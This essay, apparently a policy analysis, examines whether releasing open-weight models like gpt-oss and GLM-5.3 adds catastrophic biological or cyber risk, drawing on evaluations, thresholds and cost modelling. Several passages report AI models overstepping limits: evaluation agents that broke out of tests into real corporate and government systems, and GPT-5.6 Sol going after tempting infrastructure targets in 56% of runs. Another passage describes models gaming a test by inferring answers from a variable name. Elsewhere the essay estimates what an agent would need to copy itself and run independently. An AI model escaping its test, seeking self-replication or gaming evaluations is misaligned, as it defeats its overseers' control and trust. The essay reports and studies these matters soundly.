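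Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI was judging its own product and wanted to release it, but the study was still a harder test than most open models had undergone.

The evidence is better for hacking than for biology. OpenAI's safety policy has a threshold called High, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well on average as o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below that threshold. The study did not compare gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI product, which the company was by then already treating as High in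 biology. It therefore does not show how far the retrained model was from one that OpenAI placed in that category.

The comparison with other open models is also incomplete, because the team retrained only gpt-oss. The other models' scores therefore understate what someone could have made of them, which strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. It also means the team did not measure how dangerous the best open model of 2025 could become.

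### Why the ceiling can rise

Wallace and colleagues measured the highest score that a model reached with any of the training methods they tried. A released model's weights stay the same for as long as anyone keeps a copy, while the list of known training methods grows. The highest score that somebody can reach from those weights may therefore rise over time, and it cannot fall. As with scaffolds, a test before release gives only a lower bound on that score.

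The team acknowledged that a better method might add more capability. Their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were basic, and they had not tried putting back the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

The team reported that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, gave up on promising approaches and guessed when it should have kept working, and seldom because it lacked security knowledge. They inferred that more training on hacking would add little, since the model had already been trained extensively as an agent. But these failures could also mean that a few hundred security puzzles were the wrong training, and that much more practice on long tasks of every kind would have raised the hacking scores too.

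As long as better open models keep appearing, an attacker will start from the newest, so it hardly matters how much further training could add to an older one such as gpt-oss. If every developer stopped releasing open models, attackers would have to work from weights that were already public, and improvements in training methods would become a main source of new danger.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

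On 16 June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a successor to GLM-5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", Z.ai wrote in a launch post quoted in *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the software company noze. The claim that both models share a base comes from Z.ai itself, but it is consistent with their published sizes of 753 billion weights each. The table gives scores from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*.

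| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 72.7 |
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits for a browser component) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym (exploits built within six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 293 |

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai largely reused the old training method but with a larger and more varied set of environments. These are simulated workspaces in which a model attempts tasks. Many of the tasks resembled long engineering jobs. In one, the model had to find out why a machine-learning system had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the results were still as good.

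Z.ai's staff could not build enough environments by hand, so they had AI agents build them and, in some cases, write the reward signals. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the attempts. Its verdicts counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. Such a safeguard matters more in training than in a scaffold, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them, while a wrong answer accepted by a scaffold affects only one result.

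Reports differ on whether Z.ai meant to make its model better at hacking. In the model card, the company calls the ability "emergent" and writes that it "developed faster than we expected". eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) repeats this description. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's article offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. According to the article, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but did not intend it to become much better at exploiting them too, as it did.

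That account is plausible and fits the scores, which rose much more on the exploit tests than on CyberGym, but the scores don't prove it. GLM-5.2 already scored 77% on CyberGym, which left little room to improve, and the CyberGym task, producing an input that triggers a known flaw, is itself an early step towards an exploit. The programming score also rose by 20 points, so some of the hacking gain may have come from general practice in long software tasks. Nobody outside Z.ai can work out how much without the training data, which the company has not disclosed.

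If general practice did contribute, a company that trains a model only to program better may also make it better at hacking, and may learn this only from tests after training. Z.ai's intentions matter less if an outsider wants a hacking model, because the outsider would reward exploits directly.

### Japan's test of the two models

A developer's own benchmark figures deserve some suspicion, but Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the UK AI Security Institute, tested both models on ExploitBench and published its results on 30 October. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the test. Each model received the benchmark's 41 known flaws in V8, a component of Chrome. It submitted exploits to a tool that ran them and awarded up to 16 points, according to how much control they gained.

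At first, GLM-5.3 scored worse than GLM-5.2, averaging 0.61 points against 2.80. The logs showed that it had never submitted anything for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three scaffold settings that controlled whether the model saw its own earlier reasoning and whether its reasoning mode was explicitly on. With the same weights, GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points, while GLM-5.2 rose only to 3.37. A tester who stopped after the first run would have concluded that Z.ai's extra training had made the model worse.

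The corrected scores are close to Z.ai's own, and GLM-5.3 still more than doubled GLM-5.2's result. GLM-5.3 reached the highest of five levels of control on eight tasks, and on seven of those it could run arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 reached the highest level on none. GLM-5.3's total of eight falls between the spring results of two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, though test conditions differed, so the comparison is loose. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, and it improved on GLM-5.2 without a new base model.

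The institute warned against reading the result as proof that GLM-5.3 can break into a real browser. The test ran V8 alone, without the layers of protection that surround it in Chrome. The flaws were also public, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them or even finished exploits. A successful exploit also does not always use the flaw that the task set. According to noze, the share that did in the ExploitBench paper ranged from 36% to 83%, depending on the model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, though the researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor.

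### Could an outsider have done the same?

GLM-5.2 was public from 16 June, so in principle anybody could have started on the same improvement. It is slightly unclear which model Z.ai started from. DeepLearning.AI's article describes GLM-5.3 as a fine-tuned GLM-5.2, in which case outsiders had the same starting point. Z.ai's phrase "same base model" could also mean that the company went back to the pre-trained model and repeated the later stages of training on a larger scale. In that case, outsiders working from the finished GLM-5.2 would have had a somewhat different task, though not obviously a harder one.

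They would also have had much of the method, because *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by the GLM-5 Team, had described the team's reinforcement learning. One of its main ideas is to have some machines generate attempts at a task while others update the weights, so that expensive chips do not sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes. This matters when a single attempt can take hours.

Computing power is a harder obstacle, because running a model is much easier than training it. Noze describes software that runs GLM-5.2 slowly on a machine with about 25 gigabytes of memory, by reading most of the weights from disk as it needs them. Ordinary training of every weight takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight. For a model of this size, that is about 12 terabytes, which would fill about 150 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Methods that leave the original weights fixed and train a small addition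 need much less memory, but may achieve less.

The Japanese institute estimated that one attempt at one ExploitBench task with GLM-5.3 costs about $16.57 at the prices Z.ai charges its customers. At that rate, $1 million pays for roughly 60,000 attempts, or sixty at each of a thousand tasks, before any spending on updating the weights. Somebody running their own chips might pay less. 60,000 attempts are enough for a serious experiment within the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed, but may be far too few to repeat what Z.ai did. The model card gives no figure for the computing Z.ai used.

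Outsiders would most obviously lack the training environments, since Z.ai's training data is not public. But exploit-building is relatively easy to build environments for, because running an exploit shows whether it works. Z.ai also used agents to produce tasks that its staff had no time to write, and outsiders can use agents too. Agents may also be reducing the expertise needed. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can improve another model by training it, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 and GLM-5.2 scored 31.7. An outsider could also distil from a stronger closed model, if that model's developer failed to prevent it.

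So far there is little sign that many people attempt training on this scale. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face shows about 410,000 downloads in a month but lists only three fine-tuned versions, compared with 37 compressed ones that run on cheaper machines. This suggests that most people who download such a model want to run it rather than train it further. Anyone training a model for crime or espionage would be unlikely to list it there, so these figures can't show how many people do so.

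A well-funded AI company or a capable state could probably have made a similar improvement to GLM-5.2, though it might have taken longer than two months. Z.ai had the advantage of having built the model, already had the team and software in place, and may have begun the extra training before June. A small group with a few million dollars might have achieved part of the gain by concentrating on exploits alone. There is no good evidence that an individual could have done so. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3, it would therefore have delayed most people, but not those with the means to do the training themselves.

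### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer who expects outsiders to retrain a model can try to give them a worse starting point by removing dangerous material from the data before pre-training. The reasoning is that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, and that methods for erasing knowledge afterwards work poorly. A little further training may bring back suppressed knowledge because it is still in the weights, whereas a model that was not trained on the material has to learn it.

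Experiments with this approach have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite work, including a 2025 study led by their co-author O'Brien, in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats and made that knowledge harder to train in later. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

OpenAI's filter on gpt-oss had no such effect. The company had removed hazardous biological material from the training data and cut several other biology-related data sets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount of this data. When neither model refused to answer the questions, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as expected from its general ability.

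The two outcomes probably differ because of how much data each team removed. A model that meets a fact fifty times instead of a hundred may learn it just as well, so halving a data set is a weak intervention. The gpt-oss result also comes from comparing two models that may differ in other ways. Casper and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that filtering can work when it removes a whole scientific field, but tends to fail on narrow topics and on general tendencies such as toxic language. Removing a whole field makes the model less useful for legitimate work, because the biology that helps someone misuse a pathogen also helps someone study a vaccine.

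Wallace and colleagues also inferred from their result that if removing the data had weakened gpt-oss so little, adversaries might gain equally little by adding biological text back. They were cautious about this, and listed further pre-training on the missing documents among the things that might still have raised the model's scores. The inference fails for a model that was filtered more thoroughly, which has more capability to regain.

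Developers can also try to train a model so that later harmful fine-tuning works slowly or badly. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at most make the work sufficiently burdensome. Like the gpt-oss ceiling, a claim that a model resists tampering covers only the attacks that somebody has tried. The added difficulty may still stop a person with one graphics card and a weekend, but it is unlikely to stop the adversary in OpenAI's study, who has technical skill and a seven-figure computing budget.

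Filtering is least promising against hacking. Programmers and defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate what attackers need from what the others need. GLM-5.3 suggests a further difficulty, since it gained its new skill at least partly through practice, by trying things on running software and keeping what worked. Filtering text does not prevent this, because a model can learn a technique by trial and error without having read a description of it.

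In biology, practice of this kind is slow because each trial may need a laboratory, so filtering knowledge out of the training data is more likely to matter. But a model with web access can look up much of what a filter removes, since developers take much of their training data from public sources. Web access was one of the main sources of improvement when Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss. Looking things up is still not as good as having learned them. A model that has learned a whole field can connect findings from papers that nobody would think to search for together, while a model with a browser has to know what to look for and then judge whether the page it finds is right.

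## Which capabilities would be catastrophic, and do released models have them?

Outsiders can add a good deal to a released model, but the argument about restraint also requires that some of what they can add be catastrophic. Developers and governments have tried to define in advance which capabilities would qualify, and the evidence on whether models have them differs greatly between areas. In OpenAI's latest generation of models, hacking ability rose sharply while performance on the hardest biological tests barely changed.

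### Where developers and governments draw the line

Some recent laws on frontier AI define the danger by the harm it causes. In an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper explained that these laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. This is a lower bar than mass death, since malicious software can do a billion dollars of damage without killing anybody.

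Safety frameworks define dangerous capabilities by what a model could help someone do, because developers deciding whether to release a model need to assess it before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. In each area, a model can reach a level called High or a more serious level called Critical. The table gives the definitions from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, and shows which levels OpenAI's models have reached.

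| Area and level | What the model can do | OpenAI models at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Help a novice who is pursuing a known pathogen | ChatGPT Agent (2025) and later models |
| Biology, Critical | Help an expert who is pursuing a novel pathogen | None so far |
| Cyber, High | Less than Critical, but enough to require extra safeguards | Several since February 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol |
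| Cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a bare goal | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Self-improvement, High | Speed up AI research substantially | GPT-6 Astra scored below the mark on a central test |

AISI separately tests whether a system can survive and copy itself autonomously, which is one of the abilities it would need to escape human control. This ability is not one of the three tracked areas.

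A developer may assign a rating as a precaution or because its tests support it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. By 1 September, after more tests, it believed that the model met the definition of Critical. Similarly, a developer that treats a model as High in biology may mean only that it could not rule that rating out.

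Even a confident rating only describes a model's ability. A model can have the relevant knowledge and still be unable to complete the task. If it does complete the task in a test, there may still be nobody who is able or wants to do the same harm in the real world.

### Biology: what models know and what novices can do

Models now outperform human experts on written biology questions. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions on each of biology and chemistry. People with doctorates scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models reached the expert level in biology in 2024 and exceeded it by up to 60% in 2025.

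Questions about failed experiments are closer to practice. OpenAI asked scientists to write out 52 laboratory procedures they had used, then insert mistakes and describe what went wrong as a result. Many of the details were unpublished, so a model could not look them up. Twelve other experts took the test, and about four fifths of them scored below 36.4%. Astra scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for questions it refused.

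Both tests measure what the model can do by itself, but the High threshold concerns what a novice can do with its help. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a procedure for a virology experiment. One group used frontier models and the other used only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times higher in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

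Because this is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities, the share of people who would succeed with AI depends on how many succeed without it. If 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible procedure, about 54% would with AI, and if only 2% did, about 9% would. AISI graded the procedures on a ten-point scale of feasibility and had some of the AI-written ones carried out in a laboratory to check the grades. The result is good evidence that AI helps novices plan an experiment, but it doesn't show whether the same novices could carry one out.

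Carrying out such a procedure takes hands-on skill, which written instructions convey poorly. OpenAI assumes in its analysis that a novice would need repeated help with problems at many steps, so one harmful answer matters less than a long series of them. The developer of a closed model therefore has many chances to notice the user and close the account, but no one monitors a novice who runs an open-weight model at home.

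Materials are another barrier, since suppliers can refuse or report a suspicious order. SecureBio tested whether Astra could help somebody get past such screening. Astra scored 0.728, against 0.726 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One answer received full marks, but SecureBio's experts doubted that it would work efficiently or reliably. Scale is also a barrier, since making a small amount of a poison does not give somebody a weapon that can kill thousands. It is less of a barrier with a contagious pathogen because infected people spread it, which is one reason researchers worry more about biology than chemistry.

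OpenAI tests for the Critical level using predictions that it can check against mostly unpublished laboratory data. These tests are a proxy for designing new pathogens and don't require anyone to design one.

| Prediction | Indicative threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a viral shell assemble properly | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
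| Which animals' cell receptors let certain bat viruses in | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Astra also fell short on a fourth test, on predicting how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve. The thresholds are imprecise, since OpenAI set most of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls the task difficult. It also retired an older test, partly because some versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a variable. Still, three scores either barely rose or rose but stayed far from their thresholds, which is reasonable evidence that Astra cannot do an expert's design work. OpenAI nevertheless says it is beginning to prepare for a model that can.

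### From novice to epidemic

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to convert test results into expected deaths, using historical cases and expert estimates. It estimates that if AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

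That figure is an average over many years with no attack and a few with very many deaths. Dividing 12,000 by the added probability of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Even at the higher risk, ten years would pass without such an attack about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), so the absence of one so far doesn't show whether the risk has risen. But the ten-point increase is an assumption, and AISI's result can't establish it, because its volunteers wrote a procedure and were not asked to make anything.

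### Biological questions and GLM-5.2

Most of these results come from closed models, but CAISI tested an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026), on a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 complied more often and in more detail than the US models in the comparison, but less often than the other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) often made its answers less detailed.

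CAISI scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would have counted against the model as much as a correct one. The test also used only prompts, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, so CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The risk from a downloaded copy depends on how much biology the model can do once it stops refusing, and the evidence on that is indirect. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, months after it began treating some of its products as High in biology. If GLM-5.2's biological ability kept pace with its general ability, an open-weight model at about the High level has probably existed since June. But CAISI did not measure dangerous biological ability directly, and only a year earlier the retrained gpt-oss was below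 the High level by OpenAI's standards.

### Hacking at the frontier

The evidence on cyber capabilities is more direct, because testers can check in a laboratory whether a model can break into real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, along with ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system, it found previously unknown flaws and used them to go from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

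Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another that it recalled. On flaws disclosed after its training data ended, Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The security company Irregular found clearer limits. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34, but Astra broke into no fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, and that neither model solved any of the seven rated Elite. Irregular and OpenAI chose different targets, so both results can be right. Together they leave some doubt about whether Astra meets the "many" in the Critical definition, since nobody has published a count of the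 well-protected systems it can defeat.

To attack an organisation, an attacker usually has to move through a whole network, and finding a flaw in one program is only part of that. AISI tests whether models can do this on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must take over from a starting foothold. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

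On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had taken over the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

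The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. No security team was watching the network, and one might have noticed an intruder during those five hours, but many organisations have nobody on watch at night. The result is also harder to dismiss than earlier ones because this range had no planted route. On other ranges, a model only has to find a path that the designers know exists.

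### What an open model at Astra's level would mean

OpenAI released Astra with refusals, automatic monitors and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. If a developer published the weights of an equally capable model, users could remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring.

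They could also try many targets cheaply. At $168 a run, attacking a thousand networks would cost $168,000, and an attack that worked on only one real network in fifty would succeed twenty times. That would be enough for an extortionist, who seldom cares which company pays. Shutting down one particular power station would be harder, because its operator may be among the best defended.

OpenAI plans for attacks that vary widely in severity: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. Any of these could pass the legal threshold of a billion dollars. Mass death goes beyond that threshold and is most plausible where people depend on the equipment under attack. Breaking into a simulated company network does not show that a model could cause mass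 death.

Defenders could use the same open model to test their own networks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes this hope of collective defence as a common argument for open release, but concludes that open-weight models favour attackers overall. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon of the NCSC says one reason is that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital that runs an agent on its own network puts its patients at risk.

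No open-weight model at this level had appeared by early December. In summer 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months. If that lag held for Astra, an open equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements cannot predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps.

AI systems have become more capable, but experts had not yet observed a corresponding increase in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Software makers were issuing fixes at record rates by September, and in November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Horne was concerned about old flaws that organisations had tolerated for years, which AI now makes much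 easier to find.

### Survival, copying and the incidents of 2026

An agent that could survive on its own would need to get money or computing power, copy itself to new machines and keep running after somebody tried to stop it. AISI tests models on simplified versions of these tasks. The success rate of models told to attempt them rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI had not seen any model try to copy itself without being told to.

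*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might detect a runaway agent, concludes that current systems have not fully demonstrated the abilities such an agent would need, but that the gap is narrowing quickly. Its evidence includes a project in which researchers asked an agent to develop an app and publish it in Apple's store. The task is harmless, but it takes many steps outside a laboratory and involves dealing with a real company's procedures.

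An agent built on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 could copy itself by downloading the weights, whereas one built on a closed model would have to steal them from a guarded data centre. Each copy would still need hardware to run on. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2's 753 billion weights fill about ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $15,000 a month, which the agent would have to earn or steal for each copy running at a useful speed. Smaller models cost less to run but are less able to sustain themselves.

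Evidence from 2026 comes from real systems rather than simulations. That summer, agents running the exploit-building test ExploitGym for OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations. Pazzanese puts the total at hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia. In most of the cases Martin describes, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

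Companies with large security budgets failed to confine these agents, which had instructions to attack something and went beyond their assigned targets. This is different from an agent escaping to operate independently on its own initiative, but it shows that models can leave a test even when their testers intend them to stay inside it. A person who runs an open-weight agent at home is unlikely to confine it better than OpenAI did.

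OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and then recreated the situation as a test. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This suggests that training can reduce the behaviour, although a model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI warns that a model with no failures in its evaluations may still be unreliable elsewhere.

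### Automating AI research

Developers watch for the ability to do AI research, which would not kill anyone directly but could help models reach every other threshold sooner. They also watch for it because people might struggle to oversee research that ran much faster than they could follow.

OpenAI's tests use real work where possible. One test uses 41 faults from the company's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra resolved 32 of them (78%), below the score that OpenAI associates with High. Astra also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model on one chip, but OpenAI notes that this does not show it can design and run training at the frontier.

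Partial automation already helps outsiders, because an agent that can find out why a training run failed supplies some of the skilled labour they lack. SecureBio saw something similar when it asked agents to rebuild specialised biological AI models from published papers. Astra's versions reached 83% of the published performance, and Sol's reached 69%. An outsider may therefore need fewer experts, even if no model can yet replace a research team.

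### Predictions of a first attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Harvard Belfer Center, October 2026), Casper, Kamachee and colleagues assume that a major attack has happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments would have contributed to it. They set the threshold for a major attack at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

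Casper told Pazzanese that an attack involving AI would probably be biological, chemical or cyber, the areas that companies and government institutes already test. Casper also said the AI would probably be either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

Predictions like these describe what form an attack would take, not when it would happen, so years without an attack would not refute them. An attack using an older closed model, or one with good safeguards, would count against the second prediction. That test could be somewhat circular, because almost any safeguard that failed will look poor after an attack. It is a real test only if people agree beforehand on what good safeguards are. Open-weight models require no such agreement, because investigators could in principle identify the model the attackers used.

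The pre-mortem works by looking for choices that could have gone differently, and Casper and colleagues think that what happens will depend largely on what companies and governments are deciding now. It therefore does not support the idea that restraint is useless.

### Why sceptics expect less

Sceptics doubt that the people who might want to cause a catastrophe will use AI to do it. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many of the anticipated threats are still hypothetical and based more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use. Terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. A group that already knows how to build bombs has little reason to spend years on a pathogen that may never work and may infect its own members.

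CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* reaches a similar view by examining how terrorist groups operate. It expects them to adopt AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Propaganda and recruitment are among the main uses it expects, because terrorism depends on publicity and AI makes persuasive material easy to produce. The danger it describes is that many groups will become somewhat more effective. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly considers AI unlikely to change what hackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

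The barriers in biology support the sceptics too. An attacker must want mass death, choose a pathogen over a simpler weapon, obtain the materials, master the practical work and avoid arrest. If each of these five conditions held independently for one person in ten, only one in 100,000 would meet them all. AI help with planning would raise one of those fractions and leave the others unchanged. Thresholds based on a model's contribution to a single step may therefore exaggerate how close anyone is to causing mass death.

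Some critics think the attention to exotic weapons is itself a mistake. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire people who understand terrorism. Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has already integrated AI into combat and daily operations. Juelich also worked on the Belfer Center paper, so concern about ordinary uses is compatible with concern about catastrophic ones.

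The historical argument is strongest for present-day biology, where AI advice is cheap and accessible but laboratory work is expensive and hard to access. The argument depends on that work remaining difficult. The West Point article itself lists dynamite, invented in 1867, among the developments that gave rise to modern terrorism. Inventing dynamite took a skilled chemist, but the people who later used it only had to buy or steal it.

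Criminals who hack for money prefer cheap and reliable tools, so they have reason to use AI as soon as it works. They already have the motive, need no laboratory and can try again after a failure. The sceptics' main remaining argument about these criminals is that no rise in attacks has been seen, but that evidence comes from a period when the most capable models were closed.

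## How quickly do other developers match the frontier?

People who can't train a model themselves can use a frontier ability only if its developer lets them or someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. In 2026, open-weight models matched the best closed models after two to eight months, depending on who measured the lag and which tests they used. Leading developers can therefore keep an unrestricted version of an ability from these people for roughly that long by keeping their own weights closed.

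### How capability spreads

Followers can start with published methods. The GLM-5 Team's report, for example, describes how to train a model on long tasks without leaving expensive chips idle. Published weights save a follower more work, because it can start from a finished model. If it cannot get a model's weights, it can use distillation, which means training on that model's outputs. Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers usually omit, such as which promising ideas failed. Stolen weights would give a follower the whole model at once.

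Capability can also spread through suppliers. Developers buy some of the simulated workspaces they use for reinforcement learning. *GLM-5.3*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, reports that American data companies have begun selling to Chinese developers too. Two rivals may therefore train on the same tasks without either copying the other. The size of this market is very uncertain, according to the essay.

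A leading developer can narrow several of these channels by publishing less, guarding its weights and blocking users who collect answers in bulk. It can do little about the falling cost of training, because cheaper chips and better algorithms eventually let others train an equivalent model from scratch, even if they have learned nothing from the leader.

### Why leaders stay ahead while dangerous levels spread

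Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model the effect of falling cost in two steps. Money buys computing operations, at a rate f_h that depends on the hardware. The operations then produce a model, whose performance depends on the algorithms, f_a. An investment of i dollars therefore gives performance

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, which helps the largest investors as much as anyone.

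Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for one image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these rates reduce the cost of a given level by a factor of

2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 1.41 × 2.52 ≈ 3.6 a year

Two examples in the paper imply that training costs fell at similar rates. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price, which implies a factor of about 3.2 a year.

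Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to reach today. A leader spends that much on its best model each year and a follower spends $10 million. The last two columns give the value of each budget at today's efficiency.

| Year | Cost of the dangerous level | What the leader's $100 million buys | What the follower's $10 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $10 million |
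| 1 | $28 million | $360 million | $36 million |
| 2 | $8 million | $1,270 million | $127 million |

The follower reaches the dangerous level after about 22 months. By then the leader's budget buys what would have cost a billion dollars at the start, so the leader is still ten times ahead. This lead doesn't keep the follower below the dangerous level, because that level stays fixed while both developers advance.

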